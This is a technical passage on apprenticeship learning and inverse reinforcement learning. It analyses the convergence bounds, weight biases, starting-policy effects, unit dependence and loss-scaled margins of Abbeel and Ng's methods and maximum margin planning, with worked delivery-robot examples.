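The number of rounds needed depends on how much of the distance each round removes. Consider the triangle formed by μ̄, μE and the new policy's μ(π). The planner chose π as the best policy under w = μE − μ̄, so π scores at least as well as the expert under w. Geometrically, μ(π) lies level with μE or beyond it in the direction of w, and the angle of the triangle at μE is at least a right angle. The new distance is the height of the triangle from μE to the opposite side. Writing L for the distance from μE to μ(π), this gives

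new distance ≤ old distance × L / √(L² + old distance²).

The fraction is always below 1. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, so L is at most √k/(1 − γ), and as long as the old distance is above ε the fraction stays away from 1 by a fixed amount. The maximum-margin method does at least as well in any one round from the same point, because its hull contains the whole line segment. From this, Abbeel and Ng conclude that both methods stop after at most

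O( k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k/((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds, where O(·) hides a constant factor. (The lemma in their appendix has k where the argument gives √k, but the final bound uses √k.) The number of states does not appear in the bound.

The argument assumes that some mixture of policies achieves μE exactly. If μE is estimated from recordings, there may be no mixture that matches the estimate, and the proof must then use a small ball around the estimate as the target instead.

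The same reasoning gives the number of recorded runs. For each feature, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average over m runs is far from its true value. Adding up these chances over the k features and converting the error to a distance shows that

m ≥ 2k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(2k/δ)

runs are enough for a policy within ε of the expert's value, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Both bounds are conservative. With fifteen features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest value any policy can have), the formula behind the first bound gives a maximum of about 11,000 rounds. The second bound, with δ = 0.05, is about 19,000 recorded runs. Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment used 30 rounds and one recording.

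Later work tightened the bound on the number of rounds. The known analysis of Frank–Wolfe removes the logarithm, and Zahavy and colleagues prove that with away steps the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε). The speed depends on the distance between the faces of the set of feature expectations, and they leave open how to estimate that distance from the environment. In a 5-by-5 grid and a driving simulator, averaged over ten runs each, the version with away steps approached the expert clearly faster. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire update the weights differently and get a bound that grows with log k instead of k log k, which is much smaller when there are many features.

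### What matching buys

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) observe in *Maximum Margin Planning* that a learner whose feature expectations match the expert's does nearly as well as the expert for every linear reward. This includes the intended reward, so the guarantee holds even if that reward is never identified.

Syed and Schapire point out that the bound holds in both directions, so the learner will do neither much worse nor much better than the expert. They gave the projection method demonstrations from a deliberately bad driver, who went slowly, hit 2.23 cars per second and left the road 8 times per second. The learned policy had the same figures. The policy from their own method drove at medium speed with no collisions and never left the road, but they had specified in advance that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad.

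Matching the expert's feature expectations does not determine the behaviour either. Suppose the only features are time in the left lane and time in the right lane, and the expert splits every trip equally between them. A mixture that spends some whole trips in the left lane and the others in the right can match the expert's feature expectations without ever driving as the expert does. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) object that many mixtures can match the same feature expectations when the demonstrations are imperfect, and that Abbeel and Ng offer no rule for choosing among them.

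### The gridworld

Abbeel and Ng compared the two methods on grids of 128 by 128 cells. The agent could move in four directions, but 30% of moves went in a random direction instead. They divided each grid into 64 regions of 16 by 16 cells, with one feature for each region. Each region had a reward with probability 0.1, so most of the 64 weights were zero. The discount factor was 0.99, and the expert followed the optimal policy.

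When μE was known exactly, the two methods approached the expert at similar rates over 30 rounds, averaged over 40 runs, and the projection method did slightly better. For the same list of policies, as in the example with F, G and H, the maximum-margin distance is never larger than the projection distance. But the two methods use different weights from the third round on, so they find different policies, and those the projection method finds can be more useful.

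In another experiment, Abbeel and Ng varied the number of recorded expert runs and compared the value of the best policy on the learner's list with the values of three simpler approaches. One of these copied the expert's action in any state the expert had visited and acted at random elsewhere. Abbeel and Ng's method came close to the expert's value after only a few runs, while the simpler approaches needed far more or never came close. Their method needed even fewer runs when it was given the regions with a reward in advance.

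The set-up favoured their method in two ways. The learner had an exact model of how the grid responds to actions, which the copying approach didn't use. Picking the best policy on the list also requires the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have outside an experiment.

### Five ways to drive

The driving experiment had no true reward at all. The car travelled at 25 metres per second, faster than everything else on a three-lane highway, and could steer into any lane or onto the verge on either side. One of the two researchers drove in the simulator for two minutes in each of five styles:

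- "Nice" avoided collisions above all, then preferred the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to the verge.
- "Nasty" hit as many cars as possible.
- "Right lane nice" kept to the right lane and swerved onto the verge to avoid cars.
- "Right lane nasty" drove on the right-hand verge and came back onto the road to hit cars.
- "Middle lane" stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, so it ran into them.

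For each style, the learner ran 30 rounds, and then Abbeel and Ng chose one policy by inspection. They report that it reproduced the style in every case. The nice driver spent 59.8% of the time in the right lane, compared with 60.4% for the learned policy. The nasty driver spent 46.7% of the time in the middle lane, compared with 32.0% for the learned policy, which also collided slightly more often than the driver did. That policy is recognizably nasty, but its feature expectations do not closely match the driver's. Abbeel and Ng describe their success as qualitative, which is accurate because they chose the policies and judged the results themselves, knowing what they were looking for.

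### Reading the weights

Each chosen policy came with the weights that had produced it. These are the ones for collisions and for the car's five possible positions:

| Style | Collision | Left verge | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Right verge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | −0.0767 | −0.0439 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
| Nasty | 0.2340 | −0.1098 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 | −0.0056 |
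| Right lane nice | −0.1056 | −0.0051 | −0.0573 | −0.0386 | 0.0929 | 0.0081 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.1079 | −0.0001 | −0.0487 | −0.0666 | 0.0590 | 0.0564 |
| Middle lane | 0.0094 | −0.0108 | −0.2765 | 0.8126 | −0.5099 | −0.0154 |

The values mostly make intuitive sense, as Abbeel and Ng note. Collisions have negative weights for the two nice drivers, positive weights for the two nasty ones and almost none for the driver who ignored other cars. The nice driver's favourite lane has the largest weight. However, Abbeel and Ng also say that their theory "makes no guarantee about any set of weights w found".

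The caution is necessary because the weights point from m, the nearest mixture of the policies found so far, to the expert. A position therefore gets a positive weight if the expert spends more time there than the mixture does, and a negative weight if the expert spends less. The car is always in exactly one of the five positions, so the expert's shares of time and the mixture's have the same total, and their differences must add up to zero. The five position weights in each row of the table do add up to zero, apart from rounding.

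The middle-lane driver shows the problem with reading such weights as preferences. This driver never left the middle lane, so the two-minute recording contains no evidence about whether the left lane is better than the right lane or the verge, yet the weights rank all of them. Because the expert spent no time in the other two lanes or on either verge, the weight for each of these positions is minus the mixture's share of time there, up to a common scale. The mixture spent nearly twice as much time in the right lane as in the left and almost none on the verges. The position weights alone therefore imply that, if the middle lane were closed, a car should leave the road rather than use either of the other lanes.

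The researchers printed only six of the fifteen weights. The features for the distance to the nearest car might change the ranking in traffic, but they could not add a preference that the demonstration lacked.

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes each w as a classifier that can distinguish the expert from every strategy found so far. The planner then looks for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert. A classifier can distinguish the expert from other strategies very well using a difference that the expert does not care about.

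### The starting policy

The method chooses weights by comparing the expert with the policies already found, so the weights depend on the starting policy, as they did in Ng and Russell's version for recorded runs. In the delivery robot example, the search from B reached the expert's policy under weights (24/41, 30/41), with t ≈ 0.94. Starting from A gives the same weights, because the planner's next policy is then B. Now suppose that the random first policy is Z, in which the robot stands idle.

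The hull of a single policy is one point, (0, 0), so the weights are (6, 4) − (0, 0) = (6, 4) and t = 7.21. Under these weights, the expert's policy is worth 52, A is worth 50, B is worth 36 and idling is worth 0. The planner therefore returns the expert's policy, and the search stops in the next round because t = 0.

| | Start from B | Start from Z |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that produced the expert's policy | (24/41, 30/41) | (6, 4) |
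| Margin t over the policies on the list | 0.94 | 7.21 |
| Smallest lead over A, B and Z with w scaled to length 1 | 0.94 | 0.28 |
| Feature with the larger weight | pedestrians given way | parcels on time |
| Choice at the second site | Q | P |

Both weight vectors are in the consistent set, and both searches end with a policy that matches the expert perfectly, so the guarantee holds for both. But the robot that started from B learns that pedestrians matter more than parcels, and the one that started from Z learns the opposite. At the second site, the first robot gives way to the pedestrian and the second delivers the extra parcel. One of them chooses wrongly unless the expert values the two outcomes equally.

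The margin of 7.21 is the expert's lead over a robot that does nothing, which any sensible policy would beat comfortably, so it is no evidence in favour of the second answer. The search ended before it reached A, and under the same weights the expert's lead over A is only 0.28. Within a run of the maximum-margin method, t never rises as the list grows, so a large t means the learner has not yet found anything close to the expert.

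Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, saw the same effect. They ran Abbeel and Ng's algorithm on a 16 by 16 grid with a separate feature for each cell, so that the weights were the reward itself. The learned rewards varied a lot from run to run, which they attribute to the random first policy, and they call the resulting w unreliable. The true reward made even rows better than odd rows, but the expert's route did not reveal this and the learned policies did not reflect it. The evidence is slight. The manuscript dates from 2011, when a conference rejected it, and Castro writes in the preface that he would not send it out for review in its current form. Still, the mechanism is the same as in the robot's two runs, and it can have a larger effect with the grid's 256 weights than with the robot's two.

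### When μE is only an estimate

With recorded data, running the search until t cannot fall any further replaces this dependence with a dependence on sampling error.

Suppose the robot's recordings give an average of (6.10, 4.07) instead of the true (6, 4), because the street happened to be busy on those days. Starting from Z, the search finds the expert's policy in the first round, as before. That policy's feature expectations are (6, 4), and no mixture comes closer to the recorded average, so t stays at 0.12 however long the search continues. The weights are the remaining difference, (0.10, 0.07). The weight on parcels is larger, so the robot chooses P. Had the average been (6.07, 4.10), the weights would have been (0.07, 0.10), and the robot would have chosen Q.

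The projection method also needs a correction here. Its formula gives α = 1.017 in the first of these cases, but α is the probability of following a policy, so it can't exceed 1. Zahavy and colleagues therefore limit α to between 0 and 1 whenever μE is an estimate.

### The margin against every policy

The other way to remove the influence of the starting policy would be to compare the expert with every possible policy instead of a list that depends on the search. This is easy in the robot example if A, B and Z are the only alternatives. The point of their hull nearest to the expert is the mixture of A and B from round 2, so the answer is (24/41, 30/41) for any starting policy.

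But the set of all policies includes randomized ones. A robot could follow the expert's policy on 99 days out of 100 and policy A on the remaining day. The expert's lead over this robot is a hundredth of its lead over A, or 0.0094 under the weights (24/41, 30/41) scaled to length 1. If the robot follows A on only one day in a thousand, the lead is 0.00094. Policies can come arbitrarily close to the expert's, so the smallest lead over all policies is zero. This is true for every w in the consistent set, so choosing the largest margin cannot single out any of them.

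The expert's feature expectations, μE, are a point in the hull of all policies, so their distance from the hull is zero. Zahavy and colleagues add that if the expert is optimal for some reward, μE lies on the hull's boundary. The consistent weights are the directions that point straight outwards from the boundary at μE. A flat part of the boundary has only one such direction, but a corner, such as the robot's (6, 4), has a range of them.

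The margin in Abbeel and Ng's method is positive only because the method compares the expert with an incomplete list of policies, and the weights it selects depend on which policies are missing. Excluding randomized policies only partly helps, since a deterministic policy that differs from the expert's in one rarely visited state also behaves almost identically. Ratliff and colleagues keep all the alternatives and instead require the expert to beat a policy by a wide margin only if that policy behaves very differently.

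## What the margin favours

When the list of alternatives is fixed, the starting policy no longer affects the result, leaving only the biases built into the maximum-margin rule. For the delivery robot, the alternatives are A, which hurries; B, which gives way too often; and Z, which stands idle.

### Equal leads, unequal angles

The expert's differences from A, B and Z are (−1, 2), (4, −2) and (6, 4), and the consistent weights point between (2, 1), where the expert ties with A, and (1, 2), where it ties with B. As w turns from the first edge to the second, the lead over A grows from zero and the lead over B shrinks to zero. The rule maximizes the smaller of the two, which is largest where they are equal:

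−w₁ + 2w₂ = 4w₁ − 2w₂, so 4w₂ = 5w₁.

Scaled to length 1, this weight vector is (0.62, 0.78), the same direction that the search from B found. With these weights, the expert scores 0.94 higher than both A and B, and 6.87 higher than Z.

The rule equalises the leads, which puts w closer to the edge of the consistent range set by B (about 12° away) than to the edge set by A (about 25° away). The middle direction, (1, 1), would give unequal leads of 0.71 over A and 1.41 over B. A lead equals the length of the difference vector times the sine of the angle between w and the corresponding edge. The difference vector for B is twice as long as the one for A (4.47 against 2.24), so the same lead requires only half the sine on B's side.

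Alternatives close to the expert therefore have the most influence. Suppose the designer adds a policy that hurries on half the days and follows the expert on the others. Its feature expectations are (6.5, 3), and it rules out exactly the weights that A already ruled out. But the expert's lead over it is only half the lead over A, so the rule turns w further from A's edge.

| Hurrying policy on the list | Direction of w | Distance from B's edge | Lead over A | Lead over B |
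|---|---|---|---|---|
| A itself | (1, 1.25) | 12.1° | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| A on half the days | (1, 1.5) | 7.1° | 1.11 | 0.55 |
| A on one day in ten | (1, 1.86) | 1.7° | 1.29 | 0.13 |

The consistent set is the same in all three rows. In the last row, including a policy that almost copies the expert shifts w so much that the expert barely beats B, whose behaviour is very different. The designer's choice of which near-copies to list therefore partly determines the reward.

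Z has no effect on w, because the expert's lead over Z is seven times the margin. Replacing Z with something worse would not change w either. Under Ng and Russell's sum of gaps, by contrast, adding Z to a list of A and B determined the answer.

### Features on which the support policies agree

A and B are the support policies here, and w is a positive combination of their difference vectors:

28/41 × (−1, 2) + 13/41 × (4, −2) = (24/41, 30/41).

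The fractions are the proportions of A and B in the mixture nearest to the expert. The same form holds for any list with a positive margin. Suppose part of w were perpendicular to every support policy's difference vector. Shrinking that part a little would shorten w without changing the expert's leads over the support policies, and stretching w back to length 1 would then increase those leads. So the best w has no such part, and any feature on which the expert and the support policies have the same total gets a weight of zero.

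If we add a third feature, pedestrians struck, which is 0 for all four policies, the learned weights become (0.62, 0.78, 0). At another site the robot can follow its usual routine, with feature values (6, 4, 0), or take a new route that delivers one more parcel on time but strikes one pedestrian, with feature values (7, 4, 1). The learned reward is 6.87 for the usual routine and 7.50 for the new route, so the robot takes the new route.

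The demonstrations provide no evidence for or against this choice. Weights of (4, 5, −1000) and (4, 5, 1000) both make the expert optimal on the original street. The rule picks zero because any other value would add length to the weight vector without widening a gap. A reader of the weights can't tell whether the expert was indifferent to striking people or the question never came up.

Adding a policy that hits someone to the list may not produce a penalty for hitting people. Policy C, with feature expectations (8, 1, 1), trails the expert by 1.09 under the existing weights, so it is not a support policy and the third weight stays at zero. Policy D, with (8, 2, 1), is closer to the expert and would trail by only 0.31, so it becomes a support policy and the weights move to the direction (4, 5, −4).

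The new penalty is still small. D differs from A only in delivering one more parcel and striking one pedestrian. Under the rule, the expert outscores A and D by the same margin, so the penalty for striking a pedestrian must equal the reward for delivering one parcel. The robot is now indifferent to the new route, and it would take a route that delivered two extra parcels and struck one pedestrian.

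Abbeel and Ng's search would find some of these policies on its own. While the third weight is zero, hitting pedestrians carries no penalty, so if it saves time, the planner will return a policy that does it, and the search will add that policy to the list. But on a street where barriers keep the robot away from people, no available policy hits anyone, so the weight stays at zero however many policies the search adds.

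### Units and the bound on the weights

When there are fewer support policies than features, the leads alone don't determine the direction of w, and the bound on its size determines the rest. If the list contains only A, for example, the best w of length 1 points along the difference vector, (−1, 2), so the learned reward has a negative weight on parcels delivered on time. A delivers more parcels than the expert does, so penalising parcels helps widen the gap. Under these weights B is worth 10 and the expert only 2, so adding B to the list removes the negative weight.

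The result also depends on the units. Suppose the designer multiplies every count of pedestrians given way to by c, perhaps by recording seconds of waiting instead of people. The difference vector becomes (−1, 2c), and so does w. Each pedestrian now counts as c units, so the weight per pedestrian is c × 2c, and the weights in the old units are (−1, 2c²). If each pedestrian takes five seconds, c = 5 and these weights are (−1, 50).

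Other bounds on w give it a different direction. The table shows the direction for three bounds, always converted back to a weight per pedestrian.

| Bound on w | Counted singly (c = 1) | In seconds (c = 5) | In tens (c = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length at most 1 | (−1, 2) | (−1, 50) | (−1, 0.02) |
| Sum of absolute values at most 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Each weight between −1 and 1 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 5) | (−1, 0.1) |

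Bounding the length of the weight vector spreads the weight in proportion to the differences in the features. Bounding the sum of the weights' absolute values puts all the weight on the feature with the largest difference. Small changes of unit therefore leave the weights unchanged, until another feature has the largest difference and takes all the weight. Bounding each weight separately gives every feature that differs a weight of 1 or −1, with only the sign taken from the data. The selected reward depends on the features' units under all three bounds.

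The separate bound also has a different effect on features that don't vary. Because the weights no longer share a limited total, the weight on pedestrians struck can take any value between −1 and 1 without changing the leads. A solver could therefore return an optimal solution with a weight of +1, which rewards striking people. Ng and Russell's programme for recorded runs uses this kind of bound.

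Something similar happens when the designer lists one feature twice, for example as "pedestrians given way" and "stops made for a pedestrian". With a bound on length and only A on the list, each copy gets a weight of 2, so giving way has a total weight of 4. The expert behaves as before, but the reward now puts twice as much weight on giving way to pedestrians.

With A and B both on the list, these differences disappear. The direction is (4, 5) under each of the three bounds and for any c, because two opposing support policies are enough to determine it when there are two features. Only the size of the margin changes. It is 0.94 under the bound on length, 0.67 under the bound on the sum and 1.2 under the separate bounds. In general, the leads determine the direction when there are as many support policies as features and their difference vectors are independent. In Abbeel and Ng's driving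 simulator, that would take fifteen support policies.

Even then, a change of units can change which policies are support policies. With A, B and D on the list and strikes counted singly, all three were support policies, and one strike cancelled the reward for one parcel. If the designer records strikes in tens, the same penalty per strike requires a weight ten times as large, which uses up more of the allowed length. In the best solution, A is then no longer a support policy, the lead over D is smaller, and a strike cancels only a fiftieth of the reward for a parcel.

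Abbeel and Ng scale each feature to lie between 0 and 1, but this convention doesn't make the units neutral. A feature whose largest possible value is far above anything the robot meets in practice will show only small differences after scaling, so it will get little weight under the bound on length. Their theory bounds the sum of the absolute values of the intended weights, while their algorithm bounds the length of w. The performance guarantee holds either way, but the rule can return different weights, as the table shows.

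Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, argue that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm relies on precise knowledge of the features, including their correct scales, which they consider unrealistic. Their own method adjusts the reward until the resulting policy is close to the expert's, and it measures each step by how much the policy changes instead of how much the weights change. With small enough steps, the sequence of policies is then the same for any smooth, reversible rewriting of the weights, including a change of units. But the method aims to match the expert's policy, and they acknowledge that many settings of the weights can do this equally well.

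### The bound as a prior

The effect of the bound is easier to judge in Bayesian terms. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over rewards before it sees any data. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the demonstrations under each reward, to get the posterior. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the reward with the highest posterior. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so any method that maximizes a measure of fit plus a preference among rewards resembles MAP estimation.

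Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this resemblance to put several earlier methods into one scheme. Their likelihood is proportional to exp(βf), where f measures how well a reward fits the data and β sets how strongly the fit counts. For the margin methods, f is built from one quantity,

f_V = (estimated value of the expert) − (value of the best policy),

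with both values computed under the reward being tested. They assign Ng and Russell's method for recorded runs the fit f_V and a uniform prior, which treats all rewards in the permitted range as equally likely. Maximum margin planning without its loss function gets f_V, or its square, and a Gaussian prior centred on zero. (The square needs a minus sign, which their formula omits.) They also cover Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic method, with a uniform prior over weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Its fit is the learned policy's lead over the expert on whichever feature gives the smallest lead. Abbeel and Ng's methods are not in the scheme.

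The proofs in Choi and Kim's *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) show that the scheme leaves out the margin. When the expert's value is known exactly, f_V can't be positive, because the best policy is at least as good as the expert. For every reward in the consistent set, f_V is 0. In the robot example, (4, 3), (3, 4) and (0, 0) all score 0, and a uniform prior can't separate them. The stated equivalence with Ng and Russell therefore recovers the requirement that the expert be optimal, but not the preference for large gaps.

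The Gaussian version is worse off. Its objective is to minimize

(value of the best policy − value of the expert)^q + (λ/2)‖w‖², with q equal to 1 or 2.

Neither term can be negative when the values are exact, and w = 0 makes both 0, so the MAP estimate is the zero reward. If sampling error makes the recorded average slightly better than any real policy, the version with q = 1 can return other weights, but they point in the direction of the error, along (0.10, 0.07) for the recorded average of (6.10, 4.07).

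The word "likelihood" is also imprecise. Under each reward, the probabilities of all possible demonstrations must sum to 1, and the constant that ensures this can depend on the reward. Choi and Kim leave this constant out for the margin methods, so exp(βf_V) works as a score but doesn't describe how an expert produces demonstrations.

The rule with a fixed list also has a Bayesian reading that keeps the margin. Instead of fixing the length of w and maximizing the smallest lead, we can require every lead to be at least 1 and find the shortest w. This gives the same direction. For the robot, the shortest such vector is (2/3, 5/6), which again points along (4, 5). The shortest w is a MAP estimate with a Gaussian prior centred on zero, under which shorter vectors are more probable, and a likelihood that is constant when every lead is at least 1 and zero otherwise. The threshold of 1 is a strange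 model of an expert, since it makes a demonstration impossible whenever the expert's lead is 0.99. The prior is still useful for understanding which weights the rule favours. For example, a bound on the sum of absolute values corresponds to a Laplace prior, whose sharp peak at zero favours weights that are exactly zero.

The Gaussian reading explains why c appears squared in the units example. The prior gives both weights the same spread in whatever units the designer uses. If the second feature is measured in seconds and each pedestrian takes five, the weight per pedestrian has five times the spread of the weight per parcel, and so 25 times the variance. The rule multiplies each entry of the difference vector by the prior variance of its weight, which turns (−1, 2) into (−1, 50). A designer who records seconds has assumed, probably unintentionally, that pedestrians are likely to matter far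 more than parcels.

It also explains the zero weight on pedestrians struck. The demonstrations contain no information about that weight, so it stays at the centre of the prior. A designer who knows striking people is bad could centre the prior for that weight on a large negative number, and the weight would stay there. Choi and Kim do something like this in a car-racing test, where they centre the weight for reaching the goal on 1 and the other four on 0.

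### Close weights and poor policies

Choi and Kim's gridworld experiment shows how much a prior can contribute. They drew the true weights from a Gaussian distribution, recorded ten 50-step runs from the expert, and averaged the results over ten such sets. The results below are for a 24 by 24 grid with 36 and with 576 features. "Softmax" means a likelihood under which the expert picks better actions more often but not always.

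| Method | Distance from true weights (36 / 576 features) | Value lost by the learned policy (36 / 576 features) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 0.85 / 2.38 | 10.74 / 13.72 |
| Softmax, Gaussian prior | 0.83 / 2.40 | 0.16 / 0.40 |
| Softmax, uniform prior | 4.45 / 13.87 | 0.13 / 1.06 |

Maximum margin planning found weights as close to the truth as the Bayesian method with the correct prior, but its policies were far worse. Choi and Kim attribute the close weights to the correct prior and the poor policies to the small amount of data. The two softmax rows differ only in the prior. With 36 features, the row with the uniform prior had weights more than five times as far from the truth as the other row, but a slightly better policy.

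The distance from the true weights is a doubtful measure of success here. It counts differences in length as errors, although doubling the weights does not change behaviour, and a Gaussian prior keeps the weights short. Choi and Kim give 0.1 as the variance of the true weights. If 0.1 was the standard deviation instead, a learner that set all 576 weights to zero would have been about 2.4 from the true weights, the same as the first two methods in the table.

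### Is the learned reward biased?

Arora and Doshi state in their survey that maximum-margin approaches introduce a bias into the learned reward. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same claim about Abbeel and Ng's method, though they expect it to be valid in some contexts. Neither work gives an argument or example for the claim. Both use it to introduce maximum entropy methods, which choose the least committed distribution over behaviour that matches the expert's features.

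The robot example supports the claim in the usual statistical sense, in which an estimate is biased if its average over repeated samples differs from the true value. If the intended weights are (4, 3), then with A, B and Z on the list and exact feature expectations, the rule returns the direction (4, 5) every time. That is about 14° off, and more recordings won't reduce the error. The error is under 2° if the intended weights are (3, 4) and zero if they are (4, 5).

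But an expert with weights (4, 3) and one with (3, 4) behave identically on this street, so any rule that returns a single direction must be wrong about at least one of them. The margin rule differs from other rules in which errors it makes. It picks a direction about 6° from the middle of the range, away from the edge set by the nearest alternative, which on this street means towards pedestrians. It also sets to zero the weight of any feature on which the support policies match the expert, so the error in that weight can be as large as the intended weight.

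Maximum entropy methods have the same problem. They also return one weight vector, and Choi and Kim's scheme treats the standard version as a MAP estimate with a uniform prior. Arora and colleagues defend this version by arguing that its distribution over the expert's possible runs assumes nothing beyond the matched features. That makes the method neutral about which runs the expert will take, but not about which reward the expert has in mind.

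## Maximum margin planning and margins scaled by a loss

When the expert is compared with a fixed list of policies, the result depends on which near-copies of the expert the designer lists. In 2006, Ratliff and colleagues presented maximum margin planning (MMP), which compares the expert with every possible policy instead. The expert must earn more reward than each policy by a margin that depends on how differently that policy behaves.

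### A loss for every state and action

The designer first assigns a nonnegative loss l(s, a) to every pair of a state s and an action a. In route planning, where each state is a cell on a map, the simplest choice is 0 for cells on the demonstrated path and 1 for all others. The loss of a new path is then the number of its cells that the teacher did not visit. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results by smoothing this loss, so that cells beside the path have a smaller loss than distant ones. For other problems, they suggest penalizing actions that differ from the teacher's in states the teacher reaches, or entering states the teacher avoids.

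Write ν(s, a) for the expected discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. The loss of the whole policy is a sum over all pairs:

L(π) = Σ l(s, a) × ν(s, a).

The expert's own loss is zero. Feature expectations are the same kind of sum, with the features in place of the loss. MMP asks for weights under which the expert's lead over every policy π is at least that policy's loss:

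w·(μE − μ(π)) ≥ L(π).

Suppose the delivery robot's designer defines a policy's loss as the number of decisions in a day that differ from the expert's. Policy A, which hurries, has a loss of 1. Policy B, which gives way too often, has a loss of 4, and the idle policy Z has a loss of 10.

### Why near-copies no longer matter

If the margin isn't scaled by a loss, the expert's smallest lead over all other policies shrinks to zero, because some policies nearly copy the expert. For example, the expert's lead over a robot that follows A on one day in 100 and the expert's policy on the other 99 is a hundredth of its lead over A.

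The robot's loss is also a hundredth of A's, because the loss is linear in visit frequencies and the robot's frequencies are a weighted average of the expert's and A's. The requirement for the robot is therefore the requirement for A with both sides divided by 100, so the same weights meet both. The smallest lead is still zero, but the smallest ratio of lead to loss can be positive, and MMP maximizes this smallest ratio.

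When the required margin was the same for every policy, adding a policy that hurries on one day in ten to the list changed the direction of the weights from (1, 1.25) to (1, 1.86). When the margins are scaled by a loss of 0.1 for that policy and 1 for A, adding it does not change the weights.

The same is true of deterministic policies that nearly match the expert's. If such a policy differs only in a state that the expert reaches once in a thousand runs, its loss and any difference in value come only from those runs.

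### The quadratic programme

MMP looks for the shortest weights that meet these requirements, and these point in the direction that maximizes the smallest ratio of lead to loss. It also allows violations at a price, since there may be no weights that make a real demonstration optimal:

minimize ½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σᵢ βᵢζᵢ^q

subject to w·μᵢE + ζᵢ ≥ w·μᵢ(π) + Lᵢ(π) for every example i and every policy π.

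Each of the n examples is a planning problem with its own map, start, goal and demonstration, and all share the same w. The slack ζᵢ is the amount by which example i may fall short of the required margin, and C sets the penalty on slack. The factor βᵢ corrects for differences in length between examples, and q is 1 or 2.

Written this way, the programme has one inequality for every policy, which is far too many to list. But if the inequality holds for the policy with the largest right-hand side, it holds for all of them. Finding that policy is an ordinary planning problem with the reward w·φ(s, a) + l(s, a), so the programme has to express the best value in that problem using linear inequalities.

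Linear programming provides one. Take any list v with one number per state that satisfies

v(s) ≥ w·φ(s, a) + l(s, a) + Σ p(s′|s, a) v(s′) for every s and a,

where p(s′|s, a) is the probability of moving to s′, with the discount already included. Each number v(s) is then at least the best value available from state s, and the list of best values itself satisfies the inequalities. So the expert's requirement holds exactly when there is some such list for which w·μᵢE + ζᵢ is at least the average of v over the starting states. The solver can treat v as extra unknowns and look for it together with w.

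For each example, the compact programme has one inequality per state-action pair, plus one more. On a map of 128 by 128 cells with eight possible moves, that is still about 131,000 inequalities and 16,384 extra unknowns per example. Ratliff and colleagues point out that solving it is at least as hard as solving the linear programme for a single planning problem, although specialized planners can often solve that problem much faster. One such planner, A*, finds the lowest-cost route through a map by using an estimate of the remaining cost to decide where to search next.

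### What the designer's loss decides

The delivery robot has only three alternatives, so we can solve its programme by hand. If all three losses are 1, the shortest weights are (2/3, 5/6), in the direction (4, 5) that the unscaled margin also gives. With losses of 1, 4 and 10, the requirements are

−w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 1, 4w₁ − 2w₂ ≥ 4 and 6w₁ + 4w₂ ≥ 10.

The shortest solution is w = (5/3, 4/3), in the direction (5, 4), and it meets the first two constraints with equality. The lead over Z is 15.3, well above the required 10, so Z does not affect the weights.

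| Loss of A | Loss of B | Loss of Z | Weights | Choice at the second site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.67, 0.83) | Q, give way |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | (1, 1.5) | Q, give way |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | (1, 1) | indifferent |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | (1.67, 1.33) | P, extra parcel |

The demonstrations are the same in every row, and the expert is optimal at the first site under all four sets of weights. The larger weight goes to parcels if B's loss is more than twice A's and to pedestrians if it is less than twice A's. The weights are equal if B's loss is exactly twice A's, as it is when each loss equals the length of the difference in feature expectations.

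So a designer who thinks only about how to count mistakes also decides how the robot will trade off parcels against pedestrians. Counting the decisions that differ from the expert's gave 1 and 4, but counting the minutes spent away from the expert's route could give other numbers, and the demonstrations don't determine which count is right.

More demonstrations can remove this influence, because the loss affects the choice only when the demonstrations don't determine it. Suppose the expert also works at the second site and chooses Q there, and the designer gives P a loss of 1. This adds the requirement w₂ − w₁ ≥ 1, and the shortest weights become (3, 4). If the expert chooses P instead, and Q has a loss of 1, they become (3, 2).

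The loss can also count differences that the features don't describe. Suppose policy T does everything the expert does but on the opposite pavement, so that it has the same feature expectations, (6, 4), but a loss of 4. The expert's lead over T is 0 under every w, so the slack must be at least 4. Because each example has only one slack, this relaxes the other requirements by 4 as well. The expert may now trail A by up to 3, needs only to tie with B, and must beat Z by 6. If slack is penalised heavily, the shortest weights are then (0.69, 0.46), in the direction (3, 2), and only the requirement for Z, the idle policy, determines them.

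### Using the loss for prior knowledge

Ratliff and colleagues propose three ways to include a designer's prior knowledge. The programme can keep w close to a prior guess rather than zero. The loss can mark certain state-action pairs as poor choices, which requires a larger margin over policies that use them. The designer can also constrain the weights directly, for example by requiring one kind of terrain to cost at least twice as much as another.

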